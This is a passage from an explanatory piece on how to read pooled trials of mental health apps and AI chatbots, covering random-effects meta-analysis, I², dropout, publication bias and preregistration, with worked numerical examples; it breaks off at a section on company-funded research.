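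AI companies have enough users to run randomised trials of rare harms. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 led to 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards across several areas of mental health, but this doesn't show whether fewer people came to harm. If a company has to release a new safeguard gradually, it could choose at random which users get it first, then compare how many people in each group later show signs of a crisis. With 800 million weekly users, OpenAI could easily find the 23,500 people needed for each group.

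## What pooled trials of mental health apps and chatbots teach

Few research teams can recruit 23,500 people per group, but they can combine existing trials. A meta-analysis averages the results of separate studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. There are still too few trials of chatbots and loneliness for a meta-analysis to settle much, as the pooled estimate for older adults showed. But there are well over a hundred trials of mental health apps, and researchers who pooled them have already encountered weak comparators, dropout and conflicting results.

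Some of the reviews below report improvement as a positive number. Their signs are reversed here so that a minus sign always means fewer symptoms.

### How to average trials that disagree

Suppose three trials of a chatbot produce these invented effects on loneliness. The standard error measures how much an estimate typically differs from the true effect by chance.

| Trial | Effect size | Standard error | Weight if all trials share one true effect | Weight if true effects differ |
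|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.60 | 0.20 | 11% | 26% |
| B | −0.10 | 0.10 | 44% | 37% |
| C | +0.10 | 0.10 | 44% | 37% |

The simplest method assumes that all three trials estimate the same true effect. Each trial's weight is 1 divided by its squared standard error, which gives 25, 100 and 100, and the weighted average is −0.07. To check the assumption, researchers calculate Q, which adds up each trial's squared distance from that average, multiplied by its weight:

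Q = 25 × (−0.53)² + 100 × (−0.03)² + 100 × 0.17² = 10

If only chance separated the trials, Q would average 2, the number of trials minus one. A value of 10 would then occur less than 1% of the time, so the true effects probably differ. The next step is to estimate how much they differ. The most common formula divides the excess in Q by a number that depends on the weights:

between-study variance = (10 − 2) / (225 − 20,625 / 225) = 8 / 133.3 = 0.06

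Here 225 is the sum of the weights and 20,625 is the sum of their squares. The estimated standard deviation of the true effects is the square root of 0.06, or about 0.24.

Random-effects pooling assumes that each trial has its own true effect, scattered around an average. It adds the between-study variance to each trial's squared standard error before calculating the weights, which become 10, 14.3 and 14.3:

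pooled effect = (10 × (−0.60) + 14.3 × (−0.10) + 14.3 × 0.10) / 38.6 = −0.16

The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.47 to 0.16. Trial A now counts for 26% of the average instead of 11%, because a large trial can give a very precise estimate for its own setting and still provide little information about others.

The confidence interval describes the average across settings. Someone about to introduce a chatbot in a new setting needs the prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new, similar study is expected to fall:

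−0.16 ± 4.30 × √(0.06 + 0.16²) = −1.4 to 1.1

The multiplier of 4.30 comes from the t distribution with 2 degrees of freedom, and it is so large because three trials give a poor estimate of how much effects vary. With 30 trials of similar sizes and the same between-study variance, the confidence interval would narrow to about −0.26 to −0.06, so the average chatbot would clearly help. But the prediction interval would still run from about −0.67 to 0.36, so the next chatbot could do harm.

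### Why I² is not the size of the variation

Most reviews summarise disagreement between trials with I², the share of the variation in their results that chance does not explain:

I² = (10 − 2) / 10 = 80%

I² depends on how precise the trials are as well as how much their effects vary, so an I² of 80% doesn't necessarily mean that the effects vary a lot, though people often read it that way. Suppose three trials with 10,000 people each find effects of −0.15, −0.10 and −0.05. Their standard errors are 0.02, so Q is 12.5 and I² is 84%, higher than in the first example. But the true effects have a standard deviation of only about 0.05, a fifth as large as in that example, and all three chatbots help a little.

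Smaller trials produce a lower I² even when the between-study variance is the same. If the trials in the first example had been a quarter of the size, I² would have been about 50%. A reader who wants to know how much results differ should therefore look at the between-study variance or the prediction interval. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about I² and reports all three measures.

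### Apps have small benefits on average

The largest meta-analysis of apps for depression and anxiety, from 2024, covers 176 randomised trials. In *Current evidence on the efficacy of mental health smartphone apps*, Linardon, Torous and colleagues found an average effect of −0.28 on depression among 33,567 people and −0.26 on generalised anxiety among 22,394. About 11 or 12 people would need to use an app for one more of them to benefit. The effects held when the researchers removed small trials and those with a higher risk of bias.

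Newer reviews report similar results. In *Transdiagnostic-focused apps for depression and anxiety* (2025), Linardon, Anderson and colleagues pooled 19 trials of apps that treat depression and anxiety together and found an effect of −0.29 on depression, anxiety and distress combined (95% confidence interval −0.40 to −0.17).

It is less clear how much of this benefit would remain in a tougher comparison. According to Simply Psychology's *Efficacy of Mental Health Smartphone Apps for Symptoms of Depression and Anxiety*, about 60% of the 176 trials compared the app with an inactive group and 23% with a placebo app. The Mental Elf reports that effects were larger against inactive groups than against placebo apps or usual care, which is what we'd expect if waiting lists enlarge effects. *Mobile apps to reduce depressive symptoms and alcohol use in youth* found the same pattern for mindfulness apps,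 whose effect on depression was −0.36 against no treatment and −0.27 against an active comparator. But those averages come from three and two trials respectively, and a gap of 0.09 could easily be chance.

A review can also leave the question unanswered by excluding trials with active comparators. *Standalone mental health apps improve symptoms*, a 2025 meta-analysis by Kulke, Fuhrmann, Berking and others, pooled 72 trials with 21,702 people. Every trial compared an app with something inactive, such as a waiting list or a sham app. Apps used without other treatment reduced depression, anxiety and sleep problems, but had no significant effect on suicidal thoughts or self-injury. This is a reason not to assume that an app that eases low mood also prevents suicide. It doesn't refute the students who said Replika saved their lives, because the trials didn't test companion apps.

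The evidence is no stronger for people with a formal diagnosis. *Digital health interventions for mental health disorders* (Crocamo, Palpella and colleagues, 2025) collected 32 pooled estimates from 16 meta-analyses of web, computer and phone programs. Eighteen of the estimates compared a program with a waiting list. Only about a third drew on at least 800 people, the number needed to detect an effect of 0.2, and the certainty of most was low or very low. *Methodological quality in randomised clinical trials of mental health apps* (Linardon, Xie and colleagues, 2025) found minimal evidence that newer app trials are better than older ones.

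### Dropout and short follow-up

*Identifying what works in mental health apps* (Kraiss, Fiß and colleagues, 2026) analysed 169 trials with 41,807 participants. By the end of treatment, 28.0% of people in the app groups and 23.7% in the comparison groups had dropped out.

The difference between those two percentages matters less than the reasons people leave. Suppose an app has no effect, and that people who drop out of either group would have scored 0.5 standard deviations worse than those who stay. Comparing only the people who stayed would make the app look better by:

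(0.280 − 0.237) × 0.5 = 0.02

That is negligible. But people may stop using an app, and stop answering its surveys, because it isn't helping them, while people on a waiting list leave for unrelated reasons. If only the app group loses people who are doing badly, the false benefit is:

0.280 × 0.5 = 0.14

This is half the average effect that Linardon and colleagues found for depression. The bias could also be in the opposite direction, if people delete an app once they feel better. Researchers can reduce the problem by analysing everyone they assigned and estimating the missing scores, but those estimates depend on assumptions about the people who dropped out. Kraiss and colleagues rated the risk of bias from dropout as low in only 47% of trials.

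Small trials can lose most of a group. In a Korean trial of the therapy chatbot Woebot, the comparison group began with 10 people, and only 3 of them contributed to the effect size in a later meta-analysis.

Most of these trials are also short. In the trials Kraiss and colleagues analysed, treatment lasted six weeks on average, and Simply Psychology reports that 56% of the 176 trials followed people for one to four weeks. Waiting lists make longer comparisons difficult, because the waiting group usually gets the app when the trial ends.

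Results from the trials that did continue are mixed. Linardon and colleagues found that the effects of apps persisted at later follow-ups. For chatbots, *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* (Tieu, Agyapong-Opoku and Agyapong, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of 32 studies that found significant short-term benefits but no significant long-term ones. This may only be because few studies measured long-term effects. Still, the evidence doesn't rule out that chatbot benefits fade. The same lack of long-term evidence makes it hard to tell whether relief from loneliness lasts.

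### Four reviews of chatbots for depression

Recent reviews that cover only chatbots report larger average effects on depression than the reviews of apps in general.

| Review | Which chatbots and users | Average effect on depression (95% confidence interval) | Prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng, Hang and colleagues | AI chatbots, average age 12 to 25 | −0.50 (−0.82 to −0.18) | Not given |
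| Feng, Tian and colleagues | Chatbots, mostly ages 15 to 39 | −0.43 (−0.62 to −0.23) | Not given |
| Zhang, Zhang and colleagues | Generative chatbots, all ages | −0.49 (−0.96 to −0.03) | −1.54 to 0.51 |
| Huang, Li and colleagues | AI chatbots for people with depressive symptoms | −0.46 (−1.02 to 0.10) | −1.50 to 0.58 |

The first two are Feng, Hang and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of AI-Driven Conversational Agents in Improving Mental Health Among Young People*, and Feng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*. The last is Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions*.

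The four averages are very close, but they are not independent because the reviews share trials. The trials of the chatbots XiaoE, Emohaa and Elomia each appear in three of the four reviews, so a mistake or a lucky result in one trial can affect several reviews.

The two reviews of young people also disagree about stress, which the table doesn't show. Feng, Tian and colleagues found that chatbots reduced stress by 0.41 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.50 to −0.31). Feng, Hang and colleagues found an effect of almost exactly zero (−0.20 to 0.19). These intervals don't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The first average comes from six trials and the second from four, and the first review accepted older participants. Someone who read only one review would form a confident and possibly wrong view of whether chatbots help with stress.

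Reviews also contain errors that readers can sometimes catch from the published numbers. Feng, Hang and colleagues report an I² of 89.7% for depression, but their Q of 39.64 from ten trials gives (39.64 − 9) / 39.64 = 77%. In the review of generative chatbots, the average effect on all symptoms is −0.30, but the prediction interval, from −1.67 to 0.85, is centred on −0.41, so it seems to come from a different statistical model. An interval built from the variances of the model used for the average would run from about −1.6 to 1.0. That review also reports 6,314 participants in its 14 pooled trials, although all 26 studies it describes had only 5,469 between them, so it must have counted some people more than once.

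None of these slips changes the main conclusion, which is that the effects of chatbots vary a great deal.

### The P value that doesn't fit

An error in the review by Huang and colleagues matters more because it concerns whether the average effect is statistically significant. They pooled 11 trials with 2,220 people and reported an effect of −0.46, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.02 to 0.10 and P = 0.01. The interval and the P value can't both be right, because if a 95% interval includes zero, P must be above 0.05.

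Readers can work out what P should be. Huang and colleagues used the Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman adjustment, which normally relies on the t distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of trials. For 11 trials the multiplier is 2.23:

standard error = (0.10 + 1.02) / (2 × 2.23) = 0.25

t = 0.46 / 0.25 = 1.8, so P ≈ 0.10

The published p-value of 0.01 may be a misprint for 0.10. It may also come from a less cautious analysis, since Huang and colleagues write that the effect lost significance when they analysed it more conservatively. The interval is the better guide because it agrees with their conclusion that the effect was not significant.

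The adjustment can change the confidence interval a lot when there are few trials. It estimates the uncertainty from how widely the results scatter, and it allows for the small number of trials. In the invented example with three trials, it would widen the interval from between −0.47 and 0.16 to between −1.00 and 0.69. Two teams could pool identical trials and disagree about significance because only one used the adjustment.

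A null result here also doesn't contradict a positive one elsewhere. *Efficacy of mobile applications in treating depression* pooled 17 app trials and found the same average, −0.46, with an interval from −0.64 to −0.28. Only the uncertainty differs, so the two results don't show that apps work and chatbots don't.

### One trial with an effect of −3.30

Much of the uncertainty in the review by Huang and colleagues comes from a 2017 trial of Woebot by Fitzpatrick and others. Without it, I² falls from 87% to 60%. The review reports an effect of −3.30 for this trial, which is larger than almost any psychological treatment achieves. It would mean that a randomly chosen Woebot user ended up less depressed than a randomly chosen member of the comparison group about 99 times out of 100.

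The trial was small, with 56 people in the analysis, but random-effects pooling gave it considerable influence. Working back from the published intervals, the between-study variance was about 0.15. The largest trial tested Minder, an app for Canadian students, and supplied 1,210 of the 2,220 participants. The approximate weights of the two trials are:

- Woebot: 1 / (0.175 + 0.15) = 3.1
- Minder: 1 / (0.003 + 0.15) = 6.5

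A trial with 22 times as many people therefore counts only about twice as much. Without the Woebot trial, the average would be near −0.3, based on a rough recalculation from the group sizes. That is much closer to the −0.28 for apps in general.

The −3.30 may be a mistake. Feng, Hang and colleagues included the same trial in their analysis of depression and didn't flag it as an outlier, which suggests they calculated a smaller effect, since their rule would have flagged anything near −3.30. The larger number could have come from a common error, mistaking a standard error for a standard deviation. A standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people, so in groups of about 28 this mistake inflates the effect by √28, or about 5.3. Undoing that would turn −3.30 into −0.62, an unremarkable result. The review doesn't show whether this happened, but checking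 the trial's data should settle it.

The prediction interval from −1.50 to 0.58 is hard to interpret until someone checks whether the outlier is an error. Taken at face value, the interval implies roughly a one-in-six chance that the intervention would truly do worse than the comparator in a new, similar trial. If the outlier is an error, the true effects vary less between trials, and that chance is probably smaller. Huang and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low.

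### Larger effects in trials of distressed people

Differences in who took part may explain some of the variation between trials. Feng, Hang and colleagues grouped their trials by participants' mental health at the start. Subclinical participants reported symptoms or screened positive for them, but had no formal diagnosis.

| Participants | Trials | Effect on depression (95% confidence interval) |
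|---|---|---|
| Nonclinical | 2 | −0.04 (−0.46 to 0.38) |
| Subclinical | 6 | −0.74 (−0.98 to −0.50) |
| Clinical | 1 | −0.91 (−1.94 to 0.11) |

The gap between the first two rows is 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 1.2. This makes sense, because people who aren't depressed have few depressive symptoms for a chatbot to reduce. Feng, Tian and colleagues also found larger effects on overall distress in clinical and subclinical samples than in nonclinical ones.

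But the nonclinical average is based on two trials. The table also omits a tenth trial, of a problem-solving chatbot for students, which the researchers removed as an outlier. Removing it raised the estimated overall benefit from 0.50 to 0.61 standard deviations.

Scores vary less among people chosen for having similar symptoms, which enlarges the effect size. This may also explain part of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain all 0.70 of it.

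The type of comparator matters less consistently in these chatbot reviews than it does for apps. Feng, Tian and colleagues found no significant benefit of chatbots over active comparators, and significantly larger effects against passive ones. Feng, Hang and colleagues found an effect of −0.62 against active comparators, about the same as their overall average. The review of generative chatbots found no significant difference between comparator types, but its estimate was too uncertain to rule out a large one. Active comparators also vary widely. That review counts both routine care and a self-help book as active, and most people would expect the book to be harder for a chatbot to beat.

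### Why differences between trials need not hold between people

It is tempting to conclude from the table above that distressed people gain more from chatbots than other people do. The table compares trials, though, and trials differ in much more than their participants. Here is an invented example with two trials:

| | Trial with a journal as comparator | Trial with a waiting list |
|---|---|---|
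| Share of participants who are distressed | 20% | 80% |
| Effect on distressed people | 0.00 | −0.40 |
| Effect on other people | −0.10 | −0.50 |
| Average effect | −0.08 | −0.42 |

In both trials, distressed people gained less than the others. But a meta-analysis that included only the first and last rows would find much larger effects in the more distressed sample, because the trials used different comparators, and the one that produced larger effects happened to be used with that sample.

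Random assignment within each trial doesn't prevent this, because nobody randomly assigned trials to recruit distressed people or to use a waiting list. A comparison across trials is therefore observational, even when every trial is randomised.

To find out whether distressed people gain more, researchers need data on individuals. They can estimate the effect on distressed people and on others within each trial, subtract one from the other, and pool the differences across trials. In the example, the difference is 0.10 in both trials, in favour of people who aren't distressed. The comparator can't distort this difference, because it is the same for everyone within a trial.

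Such evidence is scarce. Feng, Tian and colleagues reviewed 31 trials and mention two in which people with worse symptoms at the start benefited more. One was about distress over appearance and the other about digestive symptoms, so we can't learn much about lonely people from either.

The 176 app trials offer an indirect clue. Linardon and colleagues found that depression scores varied less in the app groups than in the comparison groups after treatment. If apps helped some people and harmed others at random, scores should have varied more. The ratio they report, −0.14, appears to be on a logarithmic scale, which would mean about 13% less variation. One simple explanation fits both this and the average effect. Suppose the comparison group averages 12 points on a depression questionnaire, with a standard deviation of 6, and the app cuts everyone's score by 13%. The spread also shrinks by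 13%, and the effect size is:

−(0.13 × 12) / 6 = −0.26

The smaller spread is evidence against the idea that a modest average hides large gains and large losses in equal measure, at least for these apps and for depression. Apps could still harm some people, since a small group who got worse would hardly change the spread, and people who dropped out aren't fully represented.

### Comparing features across trials

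Comparisons between product features have the same weakness. Huang and colleagues rated chatbots on six features, such as how emotionally responsive they were, and compared trials that scored high with trials that scored low. They based the ratings on published descriptions, not on using the chatbots, and they describe the results as exploratory.

They also misread one result. A Chinese trial of the chatbot XiaoNan had an effect of −0.94. They call this a "significant negative effect" and suggest that too little interaction limited the benefit, because they had rated the chatbot low for how often people interacted with it. But by their own convention, a negative number means that symptoms improved more with the chatbot, so XiaoNan was one of the more successful chatbots in the review.

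Kraiss and colleagues were more systematic, recording which of 34 techniques, such as relaxation or problem-solving, each group in each trial received, including the comparison groups. Most techniques were associated with a reduction in depression, and apps with more techniques did better.

However, the app groups received about 6.8 techniques on average and the comparison groups 0.7. Relaxation, for example, was used in 99 app groups and only 5 comparison groups, so nearly everyone who got relaxation exercises was in an app group. The apparent benefit of relaxation, −0.30, is about the same as the general benefit of an app. Results for rare techniques were also unstable. The association for imagery-based exposure, in which people imagine what they fear, shrank from −0.76 to −0.25 once the researchers removed outliers.

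The same caution applies to Linardon and colleagues' finding that apps with chatbot features had larger average effects on depression than apps without them. Those apps may also have had better content or more motivated users, or been tested against weaker comparators. A trial that gave people the same app with or without the chatbot would isolate the chatbot's effect.

### How far the results apply to AI companions

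These reviews are mostly about treatment. Of the 31 trials in the review by Feng, Tian and colleagues, 21 used cognitive behavioural therapy. Eighteen used chatbots that followed fixed rules, and only three tested generative ones, which compose new replies as ChatGPT and Replika do. Users' most common complaint was that conversations were repetitive and rigid. That complaint is much less likely with a current model, as are some of the limits that such conversations placed on users' attachment.

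The review of generative chatbots by Zhang and colleagues is less relevant than it sounds, because its 14 trials tested very different uses. Several tested support for mental health, including the Therabot trial. Others measured anxiety in people given ChatGPT's explanations before an anaesthetic or knee surgery, or in students who practised spoken English with a chatbot. Replika appears only in one 20-minute experiment on emotions.

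Nineteen of the review's 44 effect sizes concern anxiety, 12 concern depression and one concerns loneliness. The only pooled trial that lists loneliness among its outcomes tested Philobot, a chatbot based on positive psychology, with 79 people over four days. An average of the other 43 effect sizes can't be used to estimate the effect on loneliness, because symptoms can improve without any change in loneliness.

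The pooled results leave out some data on loneliness. Two of the 11 trials in the review by Huang and colleagues also measured loneliness with a version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale, but the review pooled only the depression results. One of the two was the Korean trial that ended with three people in its comparison group. None of the chatbot reviews pooled effects on emotional dependence or time spent with other people, the two outcomes where an AI companion is most likely to differ from a course of therapy exercises.

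In the generative review, chatbots whose main purpose was social interaction or emotional support had an average effect of −0.77, while those that helped with a specific task had an effect of −0.01. This doesn't show that companions work better than therapy chatbots, because the review defines the task group to include chatbots that explain surgery or teach English, as well as those that deliver therapy exercises. Much of the gap may exist because chatbots designed for purposes such as explaining an anaesthetic do little for people's mental health. The −0.77 effect also narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.06), and it describes improvements in symptoms over a few weeks, mostly among people who had not chosen the chatbot as a friend.

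## How publication selects and changes findings

A pooled average covers only the trials that reviewers can find. Publication bias arises when a study's results affect whether researchers write it up or a journal accepts it. If trials showing a benefit are more likely to be published, the average will be too favourable, even if every published trial was well run.

### How a small benefit can look large

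Suppose a chatbot's true benefit is 0.10 standard deviations, and many teams test it with 50 people in each group. The standard error of each trial is:

√(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.20

If the true benefit is 0.10 and a trial's standard error is 0.20, the trial's estimate must be at least 0.39 (1.96 × 0.20) to show a statistically significant benefit. About 7% of such trials will produce an estimate that high by chance. If journals publish only those, the published estimates will average about 0.48, nearly five times the true benefit.

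Real selection is usually milder. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a study of antidepressant trials in which 98% of positive trials were published, compared with 48% of negative ones. The table applies those rates to the invented chatbot trials, counting a trial as positive if it found a significant benefit.

| Which trials appear | Share of all trials | Average published benefit |
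|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100% | 0.10 |
| 98% of significant benefits and 48% of the rest | 52% | 0.13 |
| Only significant benefits | 7% | 0.48 |

Publication bias as strong as that in the antidepressant trials would inflate this average by about a quarter. The bias would have to be much stronger to make a trivial benefit look moderate.

Selective publication also inflates the average effect less when trials are larger. If only significant benefits were published, about 35% of trials with 500 people per group would appear, and their average effect would be 0.17.

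### Looking for trials that are missing

Researchers can use that difference between small and large trials to look for publication bias. In a funnel plot, each trial is a dot, with its effect on one axis and its standard error on the other. Small trials scatter widely and large ones cluster, so the dots should form a symmetrical funnel. If small trials with poor results are missing, one side of the funnel will have a gap.

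Egger's test checks for this lopsidedness by fitting a line:

effect = a + b × standard error

If b is zero, the average effect is the same in small and large trials. In the example where only significant benefits are published, the average effect is 0.48 in trials with 50 people per group and 0.17 in trials with 500. The standard errors are 0.20 and 0.063, so b is the difference in effect divided by the difference in standard error, (0.48 − 0.17) / (0.20 − 0.063), or about 2.3.

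Trim-and-fill tries to correct the average for missing studies. It removes the small trials that make the funnel plot lopsided, estimates the centre from the rest, then restores the removed trials and adds an invented mirror image of each on the other side. In *Internet-delivered transdiagnostic psychological treatments for individuals with depression, anxiety or both*, a review of online therapy, this reduced the benefit for depression from 0.52 to 0.29. In *Smartphone apps for depression and anxiety*, trim-and-fill added six trials and reduced the average improvement from 0.62 to 0.52. The app figures compare people with their own earlier scores, so even the corrected average includes recovery that would have happened without an app.

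Both methods assume that small and large trials would find the same effect if none were missing. But suppose small trials recruit depressed patients and use a waiting list, while large ones recruit students in general and use an active comparator. The small trials would find larger benefits even if researchers had published every trial, and trim-and-fill would then add estimated results for trials that nobody ran.

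### Two chatbot reviews, two verdicts

The two reviews of chatbots for young people reached different conclusions about publication bias. P is the result of Egger's test.

| Review and outcome | Trials | P | Trials added by trim-and-fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng, Tian and colleagues: overall distress | 21 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Feng, Tian and colleagues: depression | 17 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Feng, Hang and colleagues: depression | 9 | 0.15 | 0 |
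| Feng, Hang and colleagues: anxiety | 9 | 0.14 | 2 |

Feng, Tian and colleagues were too reassuring in concluding that any bias had a "negligible impact". They relied on the fact that trim-and-fill added no trials, but that method can fail to detect missing trials when effects vary as much as they did here, and Egger's test had found an asymmetric funnel plot. Later in the paper, they warn that unpublished trials could mean the true effect is smaller.

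The depression result from Feng, Hang and colleagues is even harder to interpret. They measure benefit as a positive number and report a b of −2.29, which means that smaller trials found smaller benefits, the opposite of the usual pattern. But with nine trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −7.1 to 2.5, which barely includes the 2.3 from the invented example where journals rejected everything except significant benefits. Severe publication bias is therefore still possible despite the P value of 0.15. Statisticians usually advise against running the test with fewer than ten trials, and this review also ran it on four trials of stress.

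For anxiety, the two methods disagreed in the other direction. Egger's test was not significant, but trim-and-fill added two trials and cut the estimated benefit from 0.17 to 0.06.

Feng, Hang and colleagues report in their abstract a benefit for depression of 0.61 "after adjustment for publication bias". Trim-and-fill had not changed the estimate. It rose from 0.50 only because they removed an unfavourable outlier, whereas correcting for missing unfavourable trials should lower an average.

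### Trials that never appear

A more direct approach is to check whether the trials listed in a registry, a public database where researchers list their trials, have published results. Al-Durra, Nolan and colleagues (2018), in *Nonpublication Rates and Characteristics of Registered Randomized Clinical Trials in Digital Health*, did this for 556 randomised trials of websites, apps, text messages and similar tools that ended between 2010 and 2013. About five years later, 27% still had no published result for any main outcome. In the group that covered mental health, along with conditions such as dementia and epilepsy, 14 of 78 trials (18%) had none.

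These rates probably understate how many trials go unpublished. Only 29% of the trials were registered before they began, and 35% of those remained unpublished, compared with 24% of the trials registered later. Some researchers register only when a journal asks for a registration number, so a trial they abandon before then never enters the database. However, ten of the unpublished trials were withdrawn and never took place.

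A simple calculation shows how much such gaps could matter. The 176 app trials found an average benefit of 0.28 for depression. If another 18% of all trials were missing and had found no benefit on average, the true average would be:

0.82 × 0.28 = 0.23

With 35% of trials missing, the average would be 0.18. The missing trials would have to show an average harm of about 0.5 to bring it down to zero. Unpublished trials could therefore make apps look noticeably better than they are, but they are unlikely to account for the whole benefit. These estimates assume that missing trials would carry the same weight as published ones. Al-Durra and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the unpublished results were worse.

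Newer trials seem harder to trace. *An assessment of the informativeness of clinical trials in digital mental health* (O'Dea, Rooke and colleagues, 2025) found no results paper for 68% of a random sample of 152 registered trials that had started between 2017 and 2023. Some of those trials were too recent to have finished, and the team searched by registration number, which many papers omit. In *User engagement in clinical trials of digital mental health interventions*, about a fifth of 184 trial articles did not clearly cite a registration number or protocol. The share of trials that researchers have shelved must therefore be lower than 68%.

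### Outcomes that change along the way

A published trial can also leave out its least favorable results. Suppose a chatbot has no effect, and a trial with 50 people per group measures six unrelated outcomes. On average, the best of the six results will show a benefit of about 0.25 standard deviations by chance. If researchers present that outcome as their main one, the chatbot will look promising. Real outcomes tend to be correlated, which makes the false benefit smaller.

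Registration lets readers catch selective reporting if it is done before the trial starts and names the outcomes. Feng, Hang and colleagues found that 8 of their 15 chatbot trials were unregistered. Of the 31 trials that Feng, Tian and colleagues assessed, 12 raised some concern about selective reporting, often because no plan was available, and two probably reported results selected from several measures or analyses. *Efficacy of Digital Health Interventions for Insomnia* reports some concern about 14 of 44 trials and serious concern about one. Taylor and Gorman (2022), in *Registration and primary outcome reporting in behavioral health trials*, cite evidence that between one-third and two-thirds of registered clinical trials were registered only after they had started.

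When a study has a plan, the published paper often departs from it. *Selective outcome reporting in trials of behavioural health interventions* found discrepancies between the two in 90% of 29 trials. These discrepancies aren't necessarily misleading, since researchers can have good reasons to change a measure.

*Selective outcome reporting across psychopharmacotherapy randomized controlled trials* found that 14% of the psychiatric drug trials it examined changed a primary outcome, the one a trial is mainly designed to test, and 83% changed a secondary one. If chatbot trials are similar, a loneliness outcome is more likely to be changed when it is secondary in a trial about depression than when it is the primary outcome.

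Papers can easily leave out harms. Linardon and colleagues found that fewer than 35% of the 176 app trials reported adverse events, although the share has grown over time. A reader can't tell whether the other trials had no adverse events or didn't mention them.

### Who gains from benefit, and who from harm

There is good evidence that journals favour "positive" results, which in this research usually means results that support a study's hypothesis. *Preregistration in practice* (Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) cites studies showing that researchers are more likely to write up such results, reviewers are more likely to recommend them, and other scientists cite them more often. Depending on what a team expected, a positive result could be that a therapy chatbot relieved depression or that AI companions made people lonelier. The same preference could therefore exaggerate benefits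 in one group of studies and harms in another.

Selective publication could even create a disagreement where none exists. Suppose that chatbots have no effect on loneliness and that 1,000 trials test them with 50 people per group. About 25 trials will show a significant benefit and 25 a significant harm, with an average effect of about 0.47 standard deviations in each direction. If journals publish only those 50, readers will see two sets of studies that contradict each other. They might then look for an explanation in the products or the users, when the contradiction comes from chance results and the omission of the other 950 trials.

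Nobody seems to have followed a set of AI companion studies from registration to publication, so whether anything like this has happened with them is conjecture. Developers have an obvious interest in favorable findings about their products, but the evidence that their funding affects publication is also thin. Al-Durra and colleagues found that 39.5% of industry-funded trials were unpublished, compared with 26.1% of others. But only 38 trials had industry funding, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference of 13 percentage points runs from about −3 to 29.

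News stories about a chatbot and a suicide probably attract more readers than stories about a chatbot that made little difference. Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, studied 71 news articles about 36 alleged cases of harm. Of the 61 reports with enough detail to classify, 35 concerned a suicide, and only one relied on police or medical documents. Those 61 reports must be articles, since there were only 36 cases. A death that several outlets covered is therefore counted several times.

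Chung and colleagues' study can't show that journalists prefer stories about harm to stories about benefit, because the team searched for words such as "suicide" and "psychosis" and kept only stories about harm. To test for a preference, researchers could take all the chatbot studies from one year and compare how much coverage findings of harm and findings of benefit received. Publicity can also exaggerate benefits, as Dartmouth's publicity for Therabot did.

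### When the press reads the first draft

Many studies of AI companions first appear as preprints, which researchers post online before peer review. Later revisions to three prominent preprints weakened claims about both benefit and harm. The apparent advantage of voice in the MIT trial disappeared, De Freitas and colleagues narrowed their claim about a week of use, and the Character.AI survey no longer showed a stronger link among people with little social support.

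A journalist who covers a preprint has little reason to write again when a sentence in the abstract changes. The MIT trial's best-known claim, that heavier users were lonelier, remained after revision. The Character.AI claim did not, yet Stanford HAI's 2026 article still made a similar one. These examples don't show how often such changes happen, because nobody notices a preprint that stays the same.

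Excluding preprints from a review may worsen publication bias, because researchers can use them to share null results that journals are reluctant to publish. Feng, Tian and colleagues excluded preprints that had not been through peer review. Feng, Hang and colleagues didn't search for unpublished work because they considered its quality relatively low. But most of the published trials in both reviews had serious weaknesses too. A better approach is to include preprints, judge them by the same standards as published studies, and check for a newer version before relying on one.

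### What a plan made in advance can fix

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, measures and planned analysis before collecting or examining the data. Researchers can still explore the data, but readers can see which tests they had planned. For example, readers can check the French trial's plan to confirm that the researchers chose their measure of "depressive affect" in advance. Among the app trials, Linardon and colleagues found that the odds of preregistration rose by about 27% a year.

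A registered report goes further by having a journal's reviewers assess the researchers' plan before data collection begins. If they approve it, the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the results, provided the team follows the plan. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, more than 300 journals now offer this format.

Registered reports seem to lower the share of positive results more than preregistration alone does. Van den Akker and colleagues compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. On average, 69% of results were positive in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. The preregistered studies were larger, with a median of 216 participants compared with 116. By contrast, an earlier study they cite found that the first hypothesis was supported in 44% of registered reports and 96% of ordinary papers.

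This is what we'd expect if much of the problem comes from which studies journals accept. A preregistered study with a null result can still go unpublished, whereas a journal agrees to publish a registered report before the results are known. But the two comparisons counted results differently, and researchers may choose registered reports for ideas they already doubt, so we can't attribute the whole gap between 44% and 96% to the format.

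Preregistration also works only if someone compares the paper with the plan. Of the trials that O'Dea and colleagues assessed, 22% had arrangements to monitor and handle departures from their protocol. In an earlier survey by the same team, 20 of 25 digital mental health researchers did not consider better trial quality an essential priority for the field.

Preregistration does not fix a weak design. A team can preregister a four-week trial with a waiting-list control group, follow its plan exactly, and still learn nothing about whether an AI companion helps more than a phone call or what happens after a year. Reviewers of a registered report can object to the design before the trial starts, when the researchers can still add a better comparator or a longer follow-up.

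That extra review takes time, and the products being studied change quickly. Journals took an average of about eight and a half months to accept the finished preregistered papers that van den Akker and colleagues examined. If reviewing a plan took as long, the company could withdraw the chatbot before the first participant used it. Researchers could avoid this problem by using a model they can download and keep, or by specifying in the plan what they will do if the product changes.

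## Research funded or supplied with data by companies

A company that pays for a study or supplies its data has an interest in the result, and it can influence the choice of comparator and the length of follow-up before reviewers can ask for a stronger comparator or a longer follow-up. But companies also know things about their users that outsiders can't find out, so ignoring their research would leave large gaps.

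### Five kinds of tie

A study can be tied to the company whose product it tests in several ways:

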